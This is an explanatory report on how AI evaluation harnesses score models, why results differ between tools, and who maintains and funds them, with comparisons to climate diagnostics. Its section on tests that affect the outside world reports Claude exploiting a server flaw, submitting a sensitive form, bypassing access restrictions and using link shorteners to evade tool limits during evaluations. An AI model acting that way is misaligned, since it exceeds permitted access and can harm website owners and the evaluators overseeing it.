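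The raw rule puts long answers at a disadvantage because it multiplies the probabilities of their tokens. If "tides" is a single token with a log-likelihood of −4, its probability is 1.8%. If the correct answer has five tokens with a typical probability of 13.5% each, its total probability is only about 0.0045%.

The per-character rule can also choose a wrong answer. Suppose the quiz had a third option, "distance between the Earth and the Sun", which is a common misconception. The word "Sun" is easy to predict after "distance between the Earth and the", so it adds length while barely lowering the log-likelihood. If the log-likelihood of all 38 characters were −15.2, the average would be −0.4 per character, and the rule would choose this option.

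Dividing by the number of tokens would cause a different problem. Models split text into tokens differently, so two models could give every answer the same probability and still get different results. EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* gives this as the reason the harness doesn't report the measure. The same article describes `acc_norm` as dividing by bytes, whereas in the current documentation it divides by characters and `acc_bytes` is a separate rule. The two counts are nearly always equal in plain English text, but many other scripts use two or three bytes per character. An `acc_norm` result is therefore hard to interpret without the software version.

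### How Inspect runs a test

Another way to avoid the problem of length is to show the model all the options with letters and have it answer with a letter. Inspect's standard multiple-choice test works this way. The same question looks like this in Inspect:

```python
from inspect_ai.solver import multiple_choice
from inspect_ai.scorer import choice
from inspect_ai.dataset import Sample
from inspect_ai import Task, task

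@task
def climate_quiz():
    return Task(
        dataset=[Sample(
            input="What causes the seasons?",
            choices=["tides", "tilt of Earth's axis"],
            target="B",
        )],
        solver=multiple_choice(),
        scorer=choice(),
    )
```

UK AISI's *Tutorial* describes the three parts of a task in Inspect. The dataset holds the questions and the right answers. The solver produces the model's answer, which for a multiple-choice question means formatting the question, labelling the options with letters and calling the model. The scorer grades the answer. A user can replace one part and keep the others, for example to test the same questions with a different prompt. Inspect can also shuffle the options in a repeatable way, in case a model tends to choose A.

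Some questions have too many acceptable answers to grade by matching text. One question in the tutorial is about how to store passwords, and its target answer is strong hashing with salt, "like Argon2 or bcrypt". A reply recommending scrypt, which is also suitable, wouldn't match. Inspect can therefore use an AI model to judge whether a reply agrees with the target. By default, the model under test grades its own answers, but users can choose a different grader, which would usually be wise.

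For an agent test, the solver is a loop in which the model chooses a tool, sees the result and decides what to do next. In the tutorial's example, a security exercise, the model has to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, on a Linux machine. It can run shell commands and Python code, but only inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes should not harm the evaluator's computer. It has three attempts and a limit of 30 messages. Users can also limit time, tokens and cost. These limits can change the result, since a model that would have found the flag in its 35th message fails.

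Inspect writes a log of every run, which users can open in a browser or load as a table with one row per question. If a large run stops halfway, users can repeat the command to continue from where it stopped. A separate package can scan the logs for problems such as refusals or a badly configured sandbox. This helps users tell whether a model scored zero because it couldn't start a program or because it couldn't solve the task.

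### Three versions of the same benchmark

In 2023, users of a public ranking of AI models run by the company Hugging Face noticed that LLaMA, then the top-ranked model, scored much lower than its developers had reported on Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects. Hugging Face used EleutherAI's harness, while LLaMA's developers had adapted code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared both with a third implementation, from Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM).

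| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI's harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Falcon-40B ranked third among these models with the original code and with HELM, but first with EleutherAI's harness, even though all three used the same questions and correct answers.

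The prompts differed slightly. EleutherAI's version left out an opening line that named the subject and added the word "Choices" before the options. The grading differed more. The original code compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. HELM took the model's most likely next token and marked the answer correct only if that token was the right letter. In Hugging Face's example, the most likely next token is "Zygote", so the model gets no point under HELM, but it still gets one under the original code if the right letter is the most likely of the four. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, each consisting of a letter followed by the text of the option.

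Scores from HELM and the original code differed by at most 2.4 percentage points for each of the eight models that Hugging Face tested, so most of the discrepancy probably came from grading whole answers instead of letters. Grading whole answers lowered LLaMA-65B's score by 15 points but raised Falcon-7B's by almost 10, from about the level of random guessing.

A developer who had reproduced LLaMA-65B perfectly and tested it on MMLU with EleutherAI's harness might have concluded that the training had failed. Volunteers soon changed the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began to rerun its whole ranking. In climate science, Schwalm and colleagues found that rankings could change depending on which observations were used. Nobody knew the exact truth in that case, but the MMLU ranking changed even though everyone agreed on the right answers.

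### Advice from the harness's developers

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) draws on three years of work on EleutherAI's harness and shows that no prompt is fair to every model. On the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, Mistral-7B answered 50.1% correctly when the harness compared the text of the answers, and 72.4% when it listed the options with letters. The same change lowered Falcon-7B's score from 40.2% to 25.9%. On the easier part of ARC, it lowered the score of an older model, GPT-NeoX-20B, from 72.4% to 26.5%, because the model often failed to follow the lettered format. If that format had been standard when GPT-NeoX-20B came out, its developers might have spent months looking for a fault in their training data.

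"Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models" mainly recommends publishing the exact code of an evaluation or, if that isn't possible, at least the full prompts, the settings and the method of extracting answers. It also criticises copying results from one company's report into another's table, because a score of 64% on MMLU can refer to different tests in the two reports. The final average can also differ by several points depending on whether all questions or all 57 subjects are weighted equally.

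EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness makes some of this easier. A task file has a version number, which developers should raise after any change that affects results, according to the harness's *Task Configuration Reference*. A user can therefore report the task, its version and the harness version in one line. The harness can also save every reply and its grade. Biderman and colleagues recommend reading some replies, since a low result sometimes has a trivial cause.

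They also want researchers to report uncertainty, which the harness calculates by default. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has only 164 problems. If a model solves 80% of them, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 164), or about 3 percentage points, so another model that solves 82% isn't clearly better. The standard error shows how much the score might change with different problems of the same kind. The evaluator has to repeat the test to find out how much the score would change if the same model tried the same problems again, or if someone reworded the prompt.

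### How much the settings matter in newer studies

Models have improved greatly since 2023, but their results still depend on evaluation settings. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 3,679 multiple-choice questions to 12 models whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download. Each model answered every question under 26 combinations of option order, prompt format and grading method, all used in published evaluations.

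The best model in the standard set-up, gemma4-31b, answered between 31% and 89% of the questions correctly, depending on the settings. The grading method had the largest effect. On average, models got 31% of the questions right under both grading methods, 40% under all prompt formats and 60% under all orders of the options.

In the standard set-up, gemma4-31b got 88%, almost its best result, so it must know most of the answers. The 31% mainly shows that at least one combination of settings suited it badly. An evaluator who saw only the 31% would underestimate the model.

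Only two of the 12 models were really contenders. Four came first under at least one combination, but two of those did so only once each, by margins of one question and three questions. The other two came first in the remaining 24 combinations, usually by about 100 questions or more.

Parupudi also found that models ranked next to each other were practically tied on the questions that both answered consistently under all 26 combinations. This is weaker evidence against rankings than it sounds, because the four pairs that differed on exactly one of these questions had only 75 to 158 of them to compare, and many were probably so easy that almost any model would get them right.

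*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) ran a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through EleutherAI's harness, HELM and Inspect with nominally identical settings and 300 questions per benchmark. The results differed by up to 21.7 percentage points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and by up to 22.7 points on BBQ, which tests for social bias. As in 2023, the packages measured different things under the same name, so none of them was necessarily wrong. On TruthfulQA, for example, EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, while Inspect compared the probabilities of the answer letters.

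Li and colleagues also tested three small models within a single harness. On XSTest, a benchmark of whether models refuse harmless requests, different combinations of settings produced all six possible rankings of the three models, so someone could have chosen settings that made any one of them look best. The models were small enough to run on a home computer, but larger models may have the same problem, since the top model in Parupudi's study had the widest range.

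### Comparing agents

An agent's result also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, manages its memory of earlier steps and decides when to stop. Many papers call this software a harness too. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, a coding agent from the model's developer, Anthropic. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the gains of 2 to 4 points that papers often present as real progress between models.

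By contrast, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that none of the three scaffolds it compared, all from finished products, was consistently better across seven models. Changing the scaffold altered about as many outcomes as rerunning the same test.

Rerunning the same agent can change many task outcomes. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, then on a second run fails eight of those and solves eight others, so 16 outcomes change. If switching to a different scaffold also changes 16 outcomes, the scaffold may have had no effect. Few comparisons include such a rerun, although it is the easiest way to check.

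The two findings are compatible. *What Does a Harness Buy?* also found that some pairs of model and scaffold did unusually well or badly. In one case, a scaffold didn't continue a reply that had been cut off. Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code may be an unusually good pair, since one company makes both. Evaluators can reduce the confusion by naming the scaffold and repeating at least one run. Inspect can run Claude Code and two similar products in its sandbox, so an evaluator can try several scaffolds on the same tasks.

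### How harnesses differ from climate packages

| | Climate packages | AI harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Output files that a modelling centre has already produced | Questions or tasks, which the harness puts to the model |
| Common format | CMIP's variable names, units and file structure | Each harness has its own task format |
| Reference answer | Observations and reanalyses, which contain errors | Usually an answer key, sometimes guidance for a grader |
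| Grading | Size of the error, sometimes converted to a score | Often right or wrong, then averaged; an AI model or a person judges open answers |
| Record | Provenance record and filled-in recipe | Versions, settings, prompts and replies |
| Rerun | Reads the same files again | Asks the model again, if it is still available |

AI evaluators can often grade against an exact answer, but the order of the answer options can still make scores misleading. In Parupudi's standard set-up, the software listed the right answer first for all 679 TruthfulQA questions, so a model that always chose A would have got them all right. Parupudi moved the right answer in other set-ups and repeated the analysis without the TruthfulQA questions.

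Climate packages benefit from a common file format. ESMValTool and ILAMB can score a simulation differently, but they read the same model output. An AI evaluation harness, by contrast, both defines the experiment and evaluates the result. If two harnesses word a question differently, the model may give different answers, and processing the answers afterwards cannot make the results comparable.

### Models that can change or disappear

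The biggest difference from climate diagnostic packages is that a harness has to run the model, so every new test requires new answers. Scientists can calculate a new diagnostic from a published climate simulation years later, even if the modelling centre has retired the model.

Researchers can keep a copy of a model with downloadable weights and test it again whenever they like, limited mainly by computing power. Many leading models are closed, so outsiders can only send questions to the company's server, if they have access at all. Biderman and colleagues mention PaLM, which Google never released in the form it had tested. LLaMA's developers couldn't run PaLM themselves, so they had to copy its results from Google's report.

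Many companies that offer models through a server don't reveal token probabilities, so a harness couldn't grade the question about the seasons by log-likelihood. It would have to ask the model to write an answer, which is a different test. The company may also change or withdraw the model. An evaluator who gets different results in January and March may not be able to tell whether the model, the settings or chance caused the difference.

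Saved replies are the closest thing AI evaluation has to the CMIP archive. If a filter failed to extract the answer from a reply such as "That makes 12", an evaluator can correct the filter and grade the saved replies again without running the model. But if the prompt left out one of the answer options, the evaluator has to fix the prompt and run the model again. Climate packages have a similar limit, because they can't evaluate a variable that the modelling centre didn't save. But a climate simulation has more uses than a file of MMLU replies, which contains little besides answers to MMLU questions. Scientists can use one simulation to study monsoons, sea ice and many things its makers never thought of.

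Publishing individual results helps even without the models' replies. Parupudi released a record of whether each model answered each question correctly under each combination of settings, so anyone can check the study's calculations in about ten seconds on an ordinary computer, without running any of the 12 models.

### When hand grading gives a different answer

Harnesses work best on tasks that software can grade, but software can't grade much of real work. The research group Epoch AI maintains an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top. Epoch also gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged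 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and that no model met the standard on any task.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two companies' previous models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had both averaged 65% a month earlier. Hong, Burnham and Bye suggest several reasons why benchmark scores can differ from performance on real work. Benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train their models for the tests. Real tasks also require a model to find out what matters before it starts. Epoch's tasks include graphic design and planning a research project, which have no answer key.

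This result shows that two models with nearly the same index can differ greatly on a particular job. Gleckler and colleagues objected to a single index for climate models on similar grounds, because a good average can hide serious errors. The result doesn't prove that Fable 5.2 is 17 points better at office work in general, since the tasks come from a single organisation and human graders can be inconsistent.

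Evaluators can use an AI model as a grader because hand grading is slow and expensive. However, Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, so Inspect's default, in which a model grades its own answers, is risky for open-ended tasks. Using a different model as the grader removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but evaluators should still check a sample of its grades by hand.

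### When a test affects the outside world

Testing an AI agent with internet access can cause harm, unlike running ILAMB on an old simulation, because the agent's actions may reach real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of incident. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

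Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact. But it suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

A sandbox like Inspect's can protect the computer that runs the test, but not a website the evaluator lets the agent reach. Evaluators can instead give the agent saved copies of web pages, or build imitation sites where submitting a form has no real effect. This would also make reruns fairer, because real websites change between runs. But an imitation site contains only what its builders thought of, so an agent that behaves well there might still find an unexpected way around a restriction on a real site.

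## Who maintains AI harnesses and chooses their tests

One task team chose the REF's diagnostics, which are the same for every modelling centre that publishes through CMIP. AI developers have no such common list, and each harness has its own owner, who decides which tests to accept and how long to keep them running. Owners can also stop developing or running their evaluation projects. Since early 2025, Hugging Face has retired its ranking of open models, Stanford has ended active development of HELM, and OpenAI has announced the closure of its evaluation service.

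### The main projects in late 2026

| Project | Who runs it | Main support | Licence | Release record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language Model Evaluation Harness | EleutherAI | Not listed in its code repository | MIT | Versions in February and May 2026 |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | British government | MIT | Ten versions in September 2026 |
| Inspect Evals, a collection of tests for Inspect | Generality Labs, a London non-profit | AISI contract and donations in 2025 | Open source | 0.22.0 in September 2026, 0.30.0 in November |
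| HELM | Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models | Volunteers since June 2026 | Apache 2.0 | 0.5.16 in April 2026, no fixed schedule |
| OpenAI Evals, the code library | OpenAI | OpenAI | MIT | No code changes from December 2024 to at least May 2025 |

EleutherAI's harness is the most widely used in research. EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) lists more than 60 benchmarks and mentions hundreds of papers that used them. In September 2025, Ecosyste.ms recorded at least 59 code contributors and 628 open issues, well over twice as many issues as ESMValTool has now. The repository had a file assigning reviewers to parts of the code but none on governance or funding, so an outsider could find out who checks a change but not who decides when the maintainers disagree about a test. Users can avoid such disagreements by running their own task files, much as a modelling centre can add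 diagnostics to its own copy of the REF.

AISI created Inspect and uses it for many of its own evaluations. AISI says more than 240 people have contributed code. Apollo Research, a safety lab, gave up its own framework after trying Inspect for three months. AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lists ten versions for September alone, so users get repairs quickly, but anyone who wants to repeat a result has to note the exact version.

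Although a government owns Inspect, not everyone who works on it has had secure funding. One programmer who had written features for it asked for money on Manifund, a website where donors support individual projects, to cover one more month of work while looking for long-term support (Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*).

HELM has been in maintenance mode since 1 June 2026 because its maintainers ran short of time. Under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers fix significant faults when they can, but nobody will add features to the software or new evaluations to the public leaderboards. Contributors may still propose a test for the software if it is "notable", which means that it is widely used, has appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, or is of significant interest to a particular community.

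According to the policy, existing tests may also break, because many send questions to companies' servers, and companies change those servers or withdraw models. Other groups continue parts of HELM. NVIDIA has its own copy, according to PyPI Stats' *nvidia-crfm-helm*, and Stanford Medicine, Microsoft and others develop MedHELM, a version for healthcare.

OpenAI has used the name Evals for two things. The first is an open-source library from 2023 with a registry of tests. OpenAI doesn't accept tests with custom code, and reserves the right to use contributed data to improve its products. A contributor's questions could therefore help train the models they were meant to test. The second is a hosted service for customers. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced the service's closure on 3 June 2026. It set the shutdown for 30 November and recommends that users move to Promptfoo,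 a company-owned harness for testing AI applications.

OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo in March. Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, say that more than 350,000 developers have used the tool and promise to keep it open source. OpenAI (2026) plans to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that use AI agents. A company that sells AI models will then own a tool that many businesses use to test them. Because the code is open, crude favouritism would be easy to detect, and other programmers could continue developing a copy if OpenAI stopped maintaining it. But OpenAI will decide which tests its own employees write and repair.

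### One test's path through Inspect Evals

Before May 2026, a researcher who wanted other people to use a new test could submit its code to Inspect Evals, whose maintainers checked submissions at length and kept accepted tests in a shared package. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* still describes the tests they prefer. A test should be well established, come from a credible source and be hard enough to separate the best models. At least one leading model should already have a published result on it, so that reviewers can check whether the new code gives a similar one. The maintainers would probably have turned down one researcher's unpublished set of 200 questions about reading tide tables.

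Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new tests on 8 May 2026. It now keeps a register, which lists tests that their authors store elsewhere. The tide-table quiz would get onto the register like this:

1. The researcher puts the quiz in a public GitHub repository, in a form that Inspect can run and other people can install.
2. The researcher sends Inspect Evals a short YAML file with a description of the quiz, the names of its maintainers and a pointer to one exact version of the code.
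3. Automatic checks confirm that the file is complete, that the repository and version exist, and that no other test has the same name.
4. Anthropic's Claude reads the code. It checks that the quiz appears runnable, matches its description and does nothing dangerous, such as stealing passwords.
5. A reviewer asks the listed maintainers to confirm the entry, then adds it to the public documentation.

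The researcher must fix any fault that the automatic checks find, but can appeal against Claude's findings. A human maintainer can overrule those findings, which is a useful safeguard because Claude also reviews tests that people will later use on it. The checks are technical, so there is little room for bias.

These checks don't establish whether the quiz's answers are right. If the researcher forgot to allow for summer time, half the answers could be wrong by an hour and the quiz would still pass them. Inspect Evals has guidelines on validity and scoring, but authors no longer have to follow them. The maintainers plan to show users how well each test complies. ESMValTool, by contrast, still has scientific reviewers as well as technical ones.

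AISI has asked for more from developers who write agent tests for its own use. Its *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires fully automatic scoring and proof that a person or a leading model has completed at least one task. The proof would catch an impossible test, such as a security exercise in which somebody forgot to include the flag the model must find. Without that proof, a model that scored zero on the exercise would look harmless.

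### Who repairs a test, and when it goes

The researcher is responsible for repairing the tide-table quiz. After correcting the answers, the researcher also has to ask Inspect Evals to point to the new version, because the register links to the old one until then. Keeping the old link helps anyone who wants to repeat an earlier result, but if the researcher changes jobs and forgets the quiz, new users will keep getting the wrong answers.

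Generality Labs maintains the older tests in the shared package. Its maintainers ask contributors to raise a test's version number after any change that could affect results. By November 2026 they accepted code only from people they had approved in advance, according to Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Others can report faults and upload logs as evidence.

Inspect Evals' guides explain how to add and update a test but don't give a rule for removing one, so a test can stay on the list after every leading model has mastered it. HELM's developers have removed at least one test, on numeracy, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm*. Inspect Evals' maintainers could mark a test as inactive if nobody has run it successfully for a year, and keep its code available for checking old results.

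### Why Inspect Evals stopped taking code

The collection grew faster than its staff. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) reports that the collection had more than 70 evaluations eight months after it was published. It had more than 90 by September 2025 and more than 120 by May 2026. Each evaluation brought its own software libraries, and two evaluations could need incompatible versions of the same library. When a widely used Hugging Face library moved to version 4.0.0, some evaluations stopped working.

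At that time Arcadia Impact, another non-profit, maintained the collection under contract to AISI. It had asked AISI for enough money to double its staff from 1.5 full-time equivalents to 3. According to Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, budget limits and a new tax requirement instead cut the staff to 1.2, with about £53,000 for September to November 2025. Arcadia calculated that answering most bug reports and proposed changes promptly would take at least 68 hours of engineering time, and it expected to have fewer than 45. Donors on Manifund gave it the $50,000 it asked for, and two of them wrote that a larger funder should take over in the long run.

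Staff at AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, who use some of the tests before companies release new models, were among the people waiting for repairs. They told Arcadia that they had to check the tests themselves because they couldn't trust the code. Some faults, such as a badly configured tool, could lower a model's score without causing an error message.

Inspect Evals' *About the Register* gives two reasons for the change in May 2026. Keeping so many tests compatible in one package had become unmanageable, and checking every submission thoroughly took too much effort. With separate repositories, an update to one test can't break another, but someone still has to check each test's quality. If 50 laboratories use the tide-table quiz, each may now have to look for the mistake about summer time, which a single reviewer might once have found for everyone.

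### The rise and closure of the Open LLM Leaderboard

For about two years, Hugging Face did something close to what the REF does. Developers submitted models with downloadable weights to its Open LLM Leaderboard, and the company used EleutherAI's harness to run the same tests on all of them, whether they came from a student or from Meta. Developers couldn't choose settings that favored their own models. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* holds 7,059 datasets from the leaderboard's first version alone, and most of these probably each contain one model's detailed results.

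| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | The leaderboard opens. Users question its MMLU results, and Hugging Face reruns the ranking |
| Mid-2024 | A second version replaces the tests with harder ones, including MMLU-Pro |
| March 2025 | The leaderboard retires |

Hugging Face changed the tests on its chatbot leaderboard in 2024 because the previous ones had "become too easy" for models, according to a company post quoted in *Chinese AI models storm Hugging Face's LLM chatbot benchmark leaderboard*. It used 300 of NVIDIA's powerful and expensive H100 chips to rerun the major open models. Alibaba's Qwen models took three of the top ten places in the new ranking.

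Hugging Face's decision to change the tests affected thousands of developers who had no vote on it. A model could fall in the rankings without getting any worse, because the new tests measured different abilities. The main tests were in English, so a team in Nairobi that greatly improved its model's Swahili might have seen no change in its rank. Hugging Face had good reasons for using a few well-known tests, since it had to run each one on every model, but this gave developers who wanted attention a reason to work on whatever those tests measured.

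On 14 March 2025, burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face's site that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead". burtenshaw presented this as a success, because the community had by then built many leaderboards of its own, and recommended starting with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. That is a fair argument for variety, but separate leaderboards for each subject don't replace one that put thousands of models through the same tests. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) stopped taking submissions to its *Leaderboards* in April 2025.

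According to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*, its team still maintains an evaluation harness called lighteval and helps other people build leaderboards. The old results remain online for researchers to study, but developers can no longer add new models to them.

### When developers and outsiders get different scores

AI developers usually run harnesses on their own models and publish the results at launch. Outside evaluators test the models later, if they have access, and may get very different scores. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that its model o3 solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%.

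Both figures may be correct. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a better scaffold, and the two used different sets of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI tested in December. Epoch's 10% is more useful to a customer deciding whether to pay for o3, since it measures the version on sale, while the 25% is more useful to someone who wants to know what such a model could do with a large budget.

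Outside evaluators can also underestimate a model. AISI found that raising the limit on computing power in agent tests changed both the models' measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. The choice of scaffold can have a similar effect. A developer knows best how to get good results from its own model, so an outside score may partly reflect the evaluator's inexperience with it.

A developer can also enter a different model from the one it releases, which is more troubling. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 did well on Chatbot Arena. The outside operator, Arena, had run the test correctly, but on a version of the model the public couldn't get. Willison (2025) reproduces Arena's statement that Meta had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, added the downloadable version,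 and changed its rules.

Climate scientists largely avoid this problem, because the REF's public results come from published files that anyone can check.

### Two ways of choosing tests

| | REF | AI harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests | A task team after surveys, with a panel to follow | The owner of each harness or leaderboard, and developers for their own reports |
| What developers supply | Output from agreed experiments, in a common format | Whatever results they choose to publish |
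| Who runs the tests | Operators of the archive; centres can also run them privately | Developers, outside evaluators, or both |
| Where results appear | One public dashboard | Company reports, papers and separate leaderboards |

The REF's list has gaps, such as ocean heat content, but anyone can see them because there is only one list. Gaps are harder to notice in AI because when a company reports eight benchmarks at launch, readers can't tell whether it ran eight or thirty. A common list would at least make omissions visible, just as an empty square in a portrait diagram shows that a centre hasn't supplied a variable.

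Common tests would also make results easier to compare. If one company reports 84% on a set of chemistry questions and another reports 71% on a different set, nobody can tell from those scores which model is better at chemistry. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, argues that government bodies such as AISI, CAISI and the EU's AI Office need results they can compare across models and companies, but that their small teams lack the capacity to produce them. It made five grants in the first half of 2026 to help with this and related problems.

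Pooling maintenance is another advantage. Programmers have to repair the same well-known benchmarks separately in EleutherAI's harness, HELM and Inspect Evals. A few well-funded tests with fixed prompts and grading rules could save much of that work, and would have prevented the confusion over MMLU.

The first argument against a common set of tests is that AI developers could game it. They have much more freedom than climate modellers to tune a model to the tests. They can train it on thousands of similar questions until it answers that kind of question well, whether or not it has improved at anything else. The more attention the common set received, the more developers would gain from doing this.

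A related problem is that a model may have seen the test answers in training. This can happen by accident, because public test questions spread across the internet, where developers collect their training data. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions on its own, but has also seen the answers to a random fifth of the test. It will get about eight of the remaining 40 questions right from memory and score about 68%. It would then rank above a model that scored 65% without having seen any answers.

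Keeping the questions secret reduces leaks but prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the answer key. Competing companies would need to trust the operator, and testing closed models would still send the questions through their developers' servers. Climate packages can use public observations with less risk, because a climate model has to calculate July rainfall from its physics and can't reproduce a memorized answer.

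AI tests also go out of date quickly. Rainfall records from 1995 are still a useful test for a climate model in 2026, because that year's rainfall hasn't become any easier to simulate. By contrast, Hugging Face had to replace its main tests after little more than a year. If an AI committee needed more than a year to get from a survey to working software, as the REF's developers did, the best models might master its tests before the software was ready.

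A common set of tests could also narrow the field, because companies would have less reason to work on languages or skills outside it, and researchers with an unusual test would find it harder to get attention. Inspect Evals' register is better here, since an unknown researcher's tide-table quiz can now appear beside tests from famous laboratories. HELM's rule also leaves room for a test that matters only to a small community.

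These objections are strong against a single permanent list that produces one overall ranking, but weaker against a small common core of tests that companies report alongside others they choose themselves. Each core test could have a named maintainer and an end date, and an outside operator could hold back some of the questions and replace them regularly. Developers would still try to do well on the core tests, but they would have less time to train for each set of questions.

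Such a core would need a steady budget, because whenever the tests change, the older models must be run again before they can be compared with new ones. AISI has the expertise and already owns a suitable harness, but its funding for Inspect Evals in 2025 didn't even cover prompt repairs. The companies could easily afford to pay, but they would have to do so without gaining influence over the questions, perhaps through a fund controlled by an independent board.
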